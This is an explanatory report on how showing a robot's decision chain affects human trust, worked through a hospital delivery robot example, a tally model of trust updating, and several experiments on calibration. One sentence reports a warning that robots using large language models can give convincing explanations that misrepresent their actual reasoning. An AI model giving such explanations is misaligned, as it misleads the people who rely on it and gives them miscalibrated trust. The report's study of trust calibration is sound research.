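# How seeing a robot's decision chain affects the growth of human trust, and what repeated experience contributes

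## Trust, decision chains and what "faster" means

Researchers in human–robot interaction study trust by asking what makes a person willing to leave a task to a robot, and whether that willingness fits what the robot can do. Much of the theory grew out of work in the 1980s and 1990s on pilots, plant operators and others who had to judge when to leave an automatic system alone and when to take over.

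People mostly come to trust a robot by watching it succeed and fail, which takes time. One proposal for speeding this up is to show them what the robot sensed, which options it considered and why it acted as it did. The proposal seems plausible, but it combines several claims, and researchers need to define "trust" and "faster" before they can test it.

### Trust and its neighbours

Discussions of trust usually start from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004): a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. A nurse trusts a delivery robot if she expects it to get blood samples to the laboratory in time, though she can't be sure it will and a patient's treatment depends on it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points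 out that trust has no role if either the uncertainty or the stake is missing.

A robot's trustworthiness is how capable and dependable it is, whatever anyone thinks of it. A robot that completes 98 of every 100 deliveries is equally trustworthy on a ward that likes it and on one that dislikes it. The position paper *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) adds that trust also depends on the person, the setting and feelings, so a robot's trustworthiness can't be inferred from people's trust in it, or vice versa.

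Reliance is a behaviour. The nurse relies on the robot when she puts the samples in its drawer and goes back to her patient instead of following it down the corridor. Lee and See strictly distinguished reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

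Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do in the current situation. The nurse shows it when she sends the robot through the main corridor, where it nearly always arrives, but carries the samples herself while builders have half the corridor closed and the robot keeps stalling. Overtrust exceeds what the robot can do, as when a porter sends it alone through the building work because it has never failed him elsewhere. Too little trust in a capable machine is called "distrust" or "undertrust". Lee and See gave real cases of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

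Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See used "resolution" for how well trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If a nurse trusts a robot that succeeds 60% of the time about as much as one that succeeds 99% of the time, the nurse's trust has poor resolution. They used "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than only to the machine as a whole.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust", a common label for roughly what this report calls calibrated trust. It also noted that writers confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. Reliance is behaviour and trust is an attitude, so an experiment in which people follow good advice and refuse bad advice shows something about their reliance, but their trust has to be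 measured separately.

### A robot meets a bed

Take an invented case. A hospital delivery robot is carrying blood samples to the laboratory when it comes upon a bed standing in the corridor. It stops, turns round and goes another way. Its decision chain, the steps that lead from sensor input to action, might run like this (all the numbers are invented too):

1. The laser scanner, which measures distance with reflected light, registers an obstacle four metres ahead where the stored map has open floor. The camera takes a picture of the same spot.
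2. Recognition software labels the shape as a hospital bed. The gap beside it is 80 centimetres wide, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide.
3. The bed has stood still for eight seconds and nobody is holding it. The software puts the chance that it will stay there at 80%.
4. The planning software lists three options: wait, squeeze past, or detour through the next corridor.
5. It estimates what each would cost in seconds. Waiting costs 20 if the bed moves and 190 if it stays, because the robot would wait two minutes and then take the 70-second detour anyway. The average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 190 = 156. Squeezing past costs 15, plus a 5% chance of bumping the bed, which the designers priced at 3,000 seconds: 15 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 165. The detour costs 70.
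6. The software picks the lowest figure, the detour.
7. The motor controller turns the wheels in opposite directions, which swings the robot round on the spot, and then drives it away.
8. The samples arrive intact, 70 seconds late.

A nurse standing by the bed sees only the end of the robot's decision chain. The robot rolled up, paused for no obvious reason and left in the wrong direction. It may have lost its way, given up on the delivery, broken down or acted sensibly, and she can't tell which from its movements. If she sees it do the same thing on ten other days and hears each time that the samples arrived, she will probably decide that it was acting sensibly, and her trust will have come from experience.

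Suppose the robot has a small screen that shows the bed, the 80% guess and the three time estimates. Transparency means making some or all of the decision chain visible and understandable, as this screen does. One way to do this is to give an explanation, a message that states the reason for a particular action, such as "Bed in the way, detour is quicker than waiting." The full screen shows the nurse why the robot left and also lets her work out what it would do in a case she has never seen. If a porter had hold of the bed, the software might put the chance of its moving at 80%. Waiting would then take an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 190 = 54 seconds, and the robot would stay where it was. She can also spot mistakes that don't affect the outcome. If the software had labelled the bed a parked trolley, the delivery would have gone just as well, but the screen would have shown the wrong label.

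Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gave a similar example from search and rescue, in which a supervisor's reaction to a robot depends on knowing its current task. If a flying robot hovers over one spot for a long time, a supervisor who believes it is returning to base will suspect a fault, but one who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will see nothing odd.

### How researchers measure trust

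Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Some researchers infer it from heart rate, gaze or brain activity, but *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) noted that these methods usually need special hardware. Most researchers either ask people about their trust or watch what they do.

The quickest way to ask people about their trust is to put a single question to them during the task. Luo, Du and Yang, in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust* (2022), had people hunt for gold in a simulated game while a software adviser recommended each move. After every map, the players rated their trust in the adviser from 1 to 9. Such a rating takes seconds, and researchers can link it to what has just happened. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) gives the example of a robot that behaves erratically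 and then completes its job. A rating taken straight after the odd behaviour shows the effect of that behaviour. But a single number doesn't include the reasons for it. A nurse who answers 6 may doubt the robot's camera, its route planning, or the motives of whoever bought it. The question also interrupts her work, and asking it more often disrupts her more.

Questionnaires measure trust more broadly. Robot studies often use the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which has a 14-item version. A questionnaire given before and after a task shows the net change in trust, but not how trust changed during the task. If a robot lets someone down halfway through and then makes up for it, the two scores may be equal. *When Robots Say No* (2025) combined a 20-question scale before and after a game with a running check on trust during it, because its robot does not immediately help the player mid-game. *Impact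 of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) gave the 14-item scale at five points in the experiment. People who fill in a scale only afterwards also have to rely on memory. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two questionnaires of this kind, so it interpreted them alongside behaviour.

The questions also vary a good deal. Of the studies reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% used questions the researchers had written for that study, and 20.6% used validated instruments. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) adds that many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about what the person intends to do. Two papers that both report "trust" may therefore have measured rather different things. People also report more trust in a robot in hypothetical situations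 than they show when they face a real risk, according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021).

Measuring observed reliance avoids that last problem. Researchers count how often people accept a robot's advice, hand it a task or leave it unwatched. But the same act can have many causes. A nurse with two emergencies will use the robot whatever she thinks of it, so researchers cannot distinguish her from a colleague who admires it by counting deliveries. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, but how closely varies widely. In some experiments they do not rise and fall together at all. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes one such experiment, with a conversational bot, whose researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

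Reliance can also start too high to show growth in trust. In the treasure game, players accepted nearly all of the adviser's recommendations from the first map to the fifth, so acceptance could hardly rise, even though trust ratings did rise when players could see the adviser's reasoning. Some people, like the nurse beside the bed, have no chance to rely on the robot, so their reliance cannot be measured. But the nurse is still forming an opinion of the robot that will matter the next time she has samples to send.

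### Three ways to look faster

Measuring how fast trust grows requires a unit of experience, and hours of use are a poor one. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* for counting the different situations in which a person has been able to judge the system's behaviour. By that measure, a nurse who has watched the robot cross an empty corridor fifty times has little experience, and she would learn more from seeing it deal with a badly placed bed than from another empty crossing. Experiments usually count trials or drives instead, which is a fair substitute only when the trials differ from one another.

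Suppose a hospital shows the robot's decision chain to some of its staff, and they report more trust than the rest. They may have started with more trust because a clear display made the robot look competent before it had delivered anything. They may have started at the same level but gained more trust from each encounter. Or their trust may have eventually reached a level that the others' never will, however long they watch the robot. The table gives invented ratings out of 10 for each pattern. Real ratings rise and fall unevenly, and researchers have formal models for that, but straight-line changes make the arithmetic easier to follow.

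| Staff | Before any encounter | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the chain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Access, higher start | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Access, steeper rise | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Access, higher final level | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If a researcher asks for only one rating, after two encounters, staff with the higher start and staff with the steeper rise both give a 6, so the researcher can't tell which effect produced it. If the researcher asks after five encounters instead, both groups still give a 6, but so do staff without access, so the researcher would conclude that transparency had done nothing. Only the higher final level shows up at that point, and staff with that pattern did not come to trust the robot sooner, since they needed three encounters to reach 6, just like staff without access. A researcher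 who relies on a single late rating can therefore miss cases where trust came sooner and mistake a higher final level for faster trust.

A 2015 on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, described by Walker and colleagues, shows how easily this could happen with real people. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust grew steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A questionnaire given only after the tenth drive would have missed that growth.

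Luo and colleagues criticised most earlier transparency studies for measuring trust only once, after people had worked with a system over many trials. In their own game, 28 people played both with and without a display of the adviser's options and reasons. The final trust ratings averaged about 8 with the display and 6.8 without it. A single rating at the end would have shown only that gap, but the repeated ratings also showed that trust rose over the five maps with the display and did not change significantly without it. The starting level is still unclear, because players first rated their trust after the first map and had already practised with the adviser on four others. To separate all three effects, researchers need a rating before any contact, another after each encounter, and enough encounters for trust to level off.

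### The claim in three parts

The idea that seeing a robot's decision chain speeds up trust combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

Lee and See held that trust in automation rests largely on observing how it behaves, and that in most cases people have to rely on a machine before their trust in it can grow. If so, trust ratings should change over repeated encounters even when people aren't shown the robot's reasoning, rising for a robot that works and falling for one that doesn't. If ratings hardly change, there is no gradual growth in trust for transparency to speed up.

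Transparency reduces the experience needed to reach a given level of trust. The argument for this also goes back to Lee and See, who distinguished three kinds of information that trust can rest on: a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). People infer one kind from another, and someone who understands the process can estimate the performance. The nurse did this when she worked out that the robot would wait for a porter, so she needed one fewer encounter. A steeper rise in trust would be the strongest evidence here. A higher start also reduces the number of encounters needed, but it may come more from the look of the screen than from anything the nurse has learned about the robot.

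Quick trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it is worse than slow trust, so trust ratings need to be compared with what the robot can actually do. Luo and colleagues could make that comparison. Their adviser, playing alone, scored on average 91.1% of what a player who knew the whole map could have scored, and they interpreted the higher trust that came with the display as mostly better calibration. With a poor adviser, the same rise would have been overtrust. Mazzola and colleagues warn that when robots use large language models to explain themselves, the explanations can convince people while misrepresenting the reasoning behind the action. A nurse who reads such an explanation on the robot's screen might reach a trust rating of 6 after two encounters and be wrong about the robot.

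## How repeated experience changes trust

Researchers have mostly studied whether encounters change trust through short laboratory tasks, in which people repeatedly rate their trust in a machine as it gets things right or wrong. Most people's ratings change, and a simple formula describes the changes fairly well. The formula also shows what a person has to see to learn anything from an encounter.

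### A running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modelled trust as a tally of good and bad experience. Call the good total a and the bad total b (Guo and Yang write α and β). Predicted trust is the good share of the whole:

trust = a / (a + b)

The result always lies between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). The totals a and b both start above zero because people arrive with hopes and suspicions. Each success then adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. These weights, which Guo and Yang call wˢ and wᶠ, differ from person to person.

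The ratio of the totals determines predicted trust, and their size determines how much each new experience changes it. A person with a = b = 2 and a person with a = b = 20 both have a predicted trust of 0.50, but one success raises the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Real ratings also vary, so the model predicts a spread of likely ratings around the average. The spread follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and narrows as the totals grow.

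As an example with invented numbers, suppose the nurse from the hospital corridor starts with a = b = 2 and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 2.

| What the robot has done | a | b | Her trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 successes | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 8 successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Then 1 failure | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Then 10 more successes | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |

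The first successful delivery raises her trust by 0.10 and the eighth by less than 0.02. One failure then erases the gain from the last five successes. She needs ten more to regain it, because each delivery is now added to a larger tally and so changes her trust less.

If the robot fails again at that point, her trust drops by 0.06 to 0.77. This is about half the size of the first drop, but she still needs ten successes to get back to 0.83. At 0.83, a is five times b, so whenever a failure adds 2 to b, a has to grow by 10 to restore the ratio. An experienced user therefore loses less trust after a failure than a new one does, but doesn't recover it in fewer encounters.

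### What follows from the formula

Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three patterns from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous value, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it settles with repeated encounters.

The oldest of these findings is that trust depends on its previous value. Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that developed faults. They concluded that operators' trust at any moment depended on their earlier trust, as well as on the latest fault and how well they and the machine were performing together. In the tally, the existing values of a and b represent the earlier trust.

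Failures usually weigh more than successes because wᶠ is larger than wˢ for most people. But the size of the change also depends on the current level of trust. For example, a porter who already thinks badly of the robot might have a = 1 and b = 9. With the nurse's weights, a success would raise his trust from 0.10 to 0.18, while a failure would lower it only to 0.08 because he has little trust left to lose.

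The same arithmetic works the other way for a robot that people trust. If someone gives successes and failures equal weight, 1 each, and has reached a = 10 and b = 2, another success raises trust from 0.83 to 0.85, while a failure lowers it to 0.77. The failure moves trust five times as far, even though both have the same weight. Experiments with fairly reliable machines may find that trust falls more after an error than it rises after a success. That alone doesn't show that people judge errors harshly, because some of this gap would appear even if they weighted errors and successes equally.

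Trust settles because each new encounter is a smaller part of a growing total. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, the formula tends towards

r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

The starting values of a and b have dropped out, so the effect of first impressions fades over enough encounters. With the nurse's weights, trust ends up at 0.82 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.43 for one that succeeds 60% of the time. Neither figure equals the robot's success rate, but whether the nurse is miscalibrated depends on what her rating means. For the 90% robot, 0.82 is too low if she is estimating the chance of a successful delivery, but it may be sensible if she is also taking into account that losing a sample does more harm than delivering one does good.

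Transparency might appear to speed up trust in several ways, each corresponding to a different change in the formula. A display that makes the robot look competent raises the starting value of a. A display that makes each encounter more informative would raise both weights. If both doubled, the nurse would reach 0.83 after four successes instead of eight, but she would still end up at 0.82 with a 90% robot. Her final level of trust would rise only if the ratio of the weights changed. For example, if the display led her to count a failure as 1 instead of 2, her trust in the 90% robot would settle at 0.90. Researchers can therefore use the model to distinguish these effects if people rate their trust often enough to estimate the weights. Guo and Yang fitted the model only to people who received plain yes-or-no alerts, so their results don't show which of these changes transparency causes, if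 any.

### How well the tally predicts

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones. They steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the images, while the drones raised alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each trial.

Guo and Yang then treated each participant in turn as a newcomer. They estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38, adjusted them to the newcomer's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest. The typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's work and 0.139 for a more recent one by Xu and Dudek. Those two models normally also use the person's actions, such as taking over control, but Guo and Yang removed that information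 so that all three models used only the robot's record. The comparison supports their rule for updating trust, but it doesn't show that only the robot's record affects trust.

Some of the model's accuracy also came from the ratings participants kept supplying. Its error rose to 0.085 when it received a new rating only every 25 trials and fell to 0.059 when it received one every second trial.

The model's fit is better evidence for some of the three regularities than for others. The model allows failures to weigh less than successes, so the finding that they weighed more for most participants is informative. But the model cannot represent trust that never settles while the robot stays equally reliable, so a good fit alone cannot prove that trust settles. Better evidence is that both rival models, which change trust by a fixed rule regardless of how much experience a person has, predicted worse.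 Most participants' ratings also visibly fluctuated early on and then levelled off.

Not everyone behaved like this, and Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", who updated their trust roughly as the model predicts. "Oscillators" gave ratings that kept swinging, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four people gave very low ratings almost every time over 100 encounters with drones that were right far more often than wrong, so a display could at most get people like them to start trusting.

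### Twenty-one people and a warning light

In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues tracked trust step by step in a simple task. They asked 21 people, mostly university students, to play quality inspectors in a simulated factory that made drinking glasses. A software adviser switched on a red light when it classified a glass as faulty. The player passed the glass or sent it for examination, saw whether it was actually faulty, gained or lost $100 of play money, and rated their trust in the adviser from 1 to 7.

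Each player worked with four advisers for 30 glasses each. The first was always right, and the others, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Yu and colleagues rescaled each player's ratings so that the player's lowest rating became 0 and the highest became 1.

Trust in the three imperfect advisers started at about 0.6. It settled after 20 to 25 glasses for the advisers that were 90% and 80% accurate, and after 26 for the one that was 70% accurate. Trust in the perfect adviser reached its ceiling after 13. By the end, players as a group trusted more accurate advisers more, and their ratings correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (r = 0.9996), although that correlation rests on only four points, one for each adviser. Because the ratings were rescaled, they can't be used to tell whether players trusted any adviser the right amount.

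Over the 30 glasses, trust in the 80% adviser rose and trust in the 70% adviser fell. Yu and colleagues concluded that the accuracy a machine needs to keep its users' trust lies somewhere between 70% and 80%. Under the tally, trust falls whenever the level it is heading for is below where it began, which would explain why there is such a threshold. If a failure weighs twice as much as a success, trust in a 75% adviser heads toward 0.60, about where the players started. The match is only rough, given the rescaling, but it suggests that the threshold depends on what people expect initially, so those who expected less would tolerate a less accurate machine.

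Failures moved trust further than successes did. A single error lowered it by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four correct answers in a row raised it by 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing. Averaging explains part of this difference, since players saw far more successes than failures and their trust was usually above the midpoint. It is harder to explain in this way why the third consecutive error lowered trust by a further 0.26, more than the first or the second. If trust followed a tally of successes and failures, each error in a run would lower it less than the one before. Perhaps players took two errors as bad luck and a third as a sign that the adviser was broken. Runs of three were rare with advisers this accurate, though, so the estimate rests on few cases.

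The effect of experience was clearer for errors than for successes. Later errors lowered trust less than earlier ones, which Yu and colleagues called the "inertia of trust". Successes seemed to affect trust most between about the tenth and eighteenth glass, whereas the tally would predict the largest effect at the beginning. Yu and colleagues described a cautious learning phase, then larger adjustments, then fine-tuning. But the difference between the first two phases was not statistically significant, so only the later slowdown in adjustment is well supported.

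Players' reliance also became a better indicator of their trust over time. Across all 30 trials with the 90% adviser, how much players trusted it had almost no correlation with how consistently they based their decisions on it (r = 0.06). From about the nineteenth trial onwards, the correlation was 0.92. A hospital that counts how often its staff use a new robot may therefore learn little about their trust in the first weeks, and more once they are used to it.

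### Settling too early

Settled trust can still be wrong. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, a 2024 virtual-reality study, found that participants judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had enough evidence. If a person's trust stops changing after 20 encounters, they may have learned enough about the robot or stopped paying attention.

Inertia becomes a problem when the robot changes. Suppose the nurse has seen 100 deliveries by the 90% robot, which brings her tally to a = 92 and b = 22 and her trust to 0.81. A faulty software update then cuts the robot's success rate to 50%. After ten more deliveries, five of them failures, her trust is still 0.75. A new colleague who started with a = b = 2 and has seen only those ten deliveries is at 0.37. Both would eventually settle at 0.33, and the colleague is already much closer to it.

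Guo and Yang don't claim that their model covers that case, since it assumes that the robot's ability stays constant. A real nurse might well notice that something had changed and discount her earlier experience. But if she averages her experience as the formula does, a long history with the robot makes her slower to notice, and she would need some way of seeing that the robot has changed.

### When the failures come

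Another odd property of the tally is that the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Suppose the robot fails on two of its first ten deliveries. The nurse finishes with a = 10, b = 6 and a trust of 0.63 whether the failures are the first two deliveries or the last two. Her average trust over the ten deliveries is 0.46 if the failures come first and 0.73 if they come last, but a questionnaire given only at the end would not show this difference.

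Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, found something similar with people operating a robot. Operators had to follow a set path without hitting objects while doing secondary tasks, and their pay depended on their performance. They could switch between levels of robot autonomy, and the robot's reliability dropped at different points in different runs. Ratings taken during the run showed that early drops damaged trust, but the usual questionnaire after the run did not show this damage. Yanco, a co-author, adds in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops affected trust during the run differently from drops in the middle or at the end.

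One explanation, based on the tally, is that the operators' trust had recovered by the time they filled in the questionnaire. Another is that the questionnaire distorted what they had felt, whether or not their trust recovered. Desai and colleagues pointed out that people who rate a whole run afterwards tend to give extra weight to its beginning and end. In either case, a robot that fails in its first week may lose people's trust just when they are deciding whether to use it.

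An earlier experiment by the same group casts doubt on the idea that trust simply follows the robot's record. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) again varied when the robot became unreliable. The drops in reliability affected trust, but a statistical analysis linked trust more strongly to the operators' own actions than to the robot's performance. The tally leaves out those actions. Someone who steered the robot into a box may feel differently about it from someone who watched it hit the box by itself, but the model would count one failure in each case. The influence could also run the other way, with operators acting differently because they distrust the robot.

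The 2013 experiment also included an early test of transparency. Twelve operators drove without seeing the robot's confidence, while another 16 saw an indicator of it in one of two forms. According to Yanco, seeing this part of the decision chain made no difference to trust. It did change how operators relied on the robot. They divided control between themselves and the robot better, but their workload increased and they switched modes more often.

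The lack of an observed effect on trust is only weak evidence that the indicator has none, because the groups were small and differed in age. The operators without the indicator were 37 on average, and those with it were 22. If age affects trust in robots, this difference could have hidden an effect of the indicator.

### Other people's encounters

People can also learn from other people's encounters with a robot. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the tally to include what a person hears from a teammate. If a colleague trusts the robot more than the nurse does, the nurse's good total grows, and if the colleague trusts it less, her bad total grows. The size of the increase depends on the gap between their ratings, how much she trusts the colleague, and a weight specific to her.

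If the nurse starts again at a = b = 2, her trust in the robot is 0.50. A colleague whom she trusts at 0.8 then tells her that he trusts the robot at 0.9, which is 0.4 higher. With a personal weight of 1, her good total grows by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and her trust rises to 0.54. Seeing one delivery succeed would have raised it to 0.60.

Guo and colleagues studied 30 people who worked in pairs with two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. Participants rated both drones before the first session. In each of the 15 sessions, each person searched ten places for threats with help from one drone. A screen then showed how many correct choices the person and the drone had made. Participants rated the drone they had worked with, passed that rating to their partner, and then rated the drone their partner had used.

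The extended model fitted the ratings with typical errors of 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, significantly less than a version that ignored the partner's reports. The extended model has two more adjustable weights per person and drone, which gave it an advantage when both were fitted to the same data. Still, in sessions when people weren't using a drone, it's hard to see how they could have formed a view of it except through their partner. Studies of how quickly trust grows may therefore undercount a nurse's experience if they count only her own encounters with the robot. On a ward where staff talk about the robot, her trust could rise between encounters.

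### Experience outside the laboratory

Guo and Yang warned that their participants had 100 encounters within a short time, and that the model still needed testing over longer periods. A nurse may encounter a hospital robot twice a week for years, and she may forget old failures, hear about new ones, or find that the robot has changed since she last saw it. The trust of Beggiato's cruise-control drivers also grew early and then levelled off, so the pattern seems to hold outside the laboratory. But those drivers all completed the same set of drives, while in ordinary life people decide for themselves how much experience to get.

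That choice makes comparisons between users and non-users hard to interpret. Suppose a survey finds that people who have ridden in driverless taxis trust them more than people who haven't. The rides may have raised the riders' trust, or the riders may have trusted the cars more to begin with, which in the tally means a larger starting a. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single survey, however many people answer it. They would need to ask the same people before and after their first ride or, better, offer rides to a randomly chosen group.

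People's choices about whether to use a robot also affect who keeps gaining experience with it. Two nurses might both start with trust of 0.50 and use the robot only while their trust is above 0.40. For one nurse, the first delivery fails, her trust drops to 0.33, and she stops using the robot. For the other, the first delivery succeeds and the second fails, so her trust rises to 0.60, then falls to 0.43, and she continues. If the robot then makes 50 good deliveries, only the second nurse's tally will include them. A later survey of the robot's users would find satisfied people and leave out the first nurse, whose trust never had a chance to recover.

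Early and late failures have the same effect in the formula only if the person keeps watching. The order of failures therefore matters, because an early failure is more likely to make the person stop.

### Fifteen cases without an answer

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the value of experience. The researchers preregistered a prediction that people's trust would match a machine's real ability more closely as they gained experience with it, but found no evidence for this.

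The machine was software that checked images of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In October 2025, 418 people in the United Kingdom each judged 15 of its predictions online. For each case, they saw the image, a score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how reliable the software was on that kind of image, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. They then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a £1.50 bonus.

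Trust averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed little. It fell by about 0.002 per case, or roughly 0.03 from the first case to the last. This decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the different introductions participants had received.

Average trust can stay the same even if people get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, so a flat average doesn't show whether their trust became better calibrated. Ventura and colleagues tried to analyse how the gap between trust and actual performance changed from case to case, but they left out the results because their statistical models didn't produce reliable estimates. Whether calibration improved in the study therefore remains unknown.

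A simple reason they might not have is that the participants apparently never found out which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues write that only the researchers knew the correct labels, and they describe no feedback after each case. A person without medical training who sees a dark mole and a melanoma score of 98 can't tell whether the software has found a melanoma or raised a false alarm. After 15 such cases, they still wouldn't know how often the software had been right.

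Guo and Yang assume that the result of every task is available immediately afterwards. Without it, there is nothing to add to either total in the tally, so trust should stay close to where it started, and it did. This finding does little to weaken the claim that people learn from watching a machine succeed and fail, but it shows how little they may learn from using one when they can't see the results.

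Yu and colleagues' players, by contrast, saw the true state of every glass and came to trust the more accurate advisers more. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because those players also had 30 trials per adviser, and their trust in the imperfect ones took at least 20 to settle. Fifteen cases might therefore have been too few even if participants had seen the correct diagnoses. An experiment that gave half the participants the correct diagnosis after each case, and kept everything else the same, would show how much of the difference feedback explains.

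Ventura and colleagues were more hopeful about the effect of experience. They had divided the cases into five packages with different mixtures of right and wrong predictions. The package people received explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched the software's performance, far more than the introduction they had read. The researchers took this as a sign that participants noticed the quality of the predictions, but it is at least as plausible that nobody did. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, people whose package was about 70% correct would look well calibrated and people with a worse package would look badly calibrated. The package explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and some of that may reflect the scores on the screen.

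Each of the five groups had a different introduction. The first saw no examples, the second saw examples of confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, but learned in addition that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a good deal, even though the lesion was the same. Surprisingly, the fifth group trusted individual predictions more than the group that saw no examples (0.73 versus 0.67).

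The warning may have raised trust because people took the admission as a sign of honesty or felt that they now understood the software better. It is less clear whether it improved their calibration. The two groups differed in calibration on three of the six performance measures that the researchers compared with trust. Their difference on a general trust questionnaire disappeared after the researchers controlled for people's background and general readiness to trust AI. The warned group's trust in individual predictions also did not differ reliably from that of the groups who had only seen examples.

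People can often see more of a robot's results than of a melanoma score's. If a delivery robot hits a bed, people in the corridor will notice. But many of its results are hidden too. The nurse won't know that the samples reached the laboratory unless someone tells her, and if they arrive late she may blame the laboratory. When the robot takes a detour, she can't see how long it would have waited behind the bed, so she can't judge whether the detour was the right choice, even if the robot arrives safely. She could repeat that encounter many times and learn little about the robot's judgement. The small screen would at least let her check the robot's reading of the scene before any result comes in.

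## Which parts of a decision chain can be shown, and when

The hospital robot's screen showed the nurse a bed, a prediction that the bed would stay where it was, and three time estimates. The designers could instead have shown her the raw laser readings, a map of the new route, or only the words "70 seconds late". She would learn something different from each, but the designers can't show her everything because she has to get back to a patient.

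### Three levels of transparency

Designers of military robots face the same choice. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sorted what an operator might see into three levels. They adapted the idea from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of a changing scene by noticing what is there, working out what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

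Level 1 covers what the robot is doing, meaning its current state, its goal and the action it plans to take. Level 2 covers why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints that limited its options. Level 3 covers the outcome that its software predicts, including the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. On the hospital robot, they might look like this:

| Level | Message on the screen |
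|---|---|
| 1: state, goal and plan | Taking blood samples to the laboratory. Turning back to use the next corridor. |
| 2: reasoning | Unattended bed in the way. Waiting would probably take longer, and squeezing past could bump the bed. |
| 3: predicted outcome | Arriving about 70 seconds late, or later if the next corridor is busy. |

Level 1 is enough to assure the nurse that the robot hasn't abandoned the delivery. Level 2 lets her check how the robot interpreted the scene and predict what it would do next time. Level 3 helps her decide whether to step in. A 70-second delay is fine for a routine sample, but she might carry an urgent one herself.

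The levels needn't build on one another. Chen and colleagues thought an operator in a hurry might need only the plan and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning in between. In Endsley's theory, by contrast, people have to notice something before they can understand it.

The boundaries between levels are also rather loose. The robot took the detour because its software predicted a shorter delay, so the 70 seconds is both a reason and a forecast. The options and expected scores displayed in Luo and colleagues' treasure game likewise fit both level 2 and level 3. Chen and colleagues themselves listed a machine's past performance under both. Two experiments that each claim to add level 3 may therefore have added different things.

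Level 3 is probably the hardest to display well, because people misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. People also take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, so "95% chance of getting past the bed" and "5% chance of bumping it" may lead to different decisions. Chen and colleagues suggested using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers and, in military settings, giving the chance of success rather than failure. That last suggestion looks risky for a hospital, because a nurse who reads the 95% figure may trust the robot more than one who reads the 5% figure, though both have the same information.

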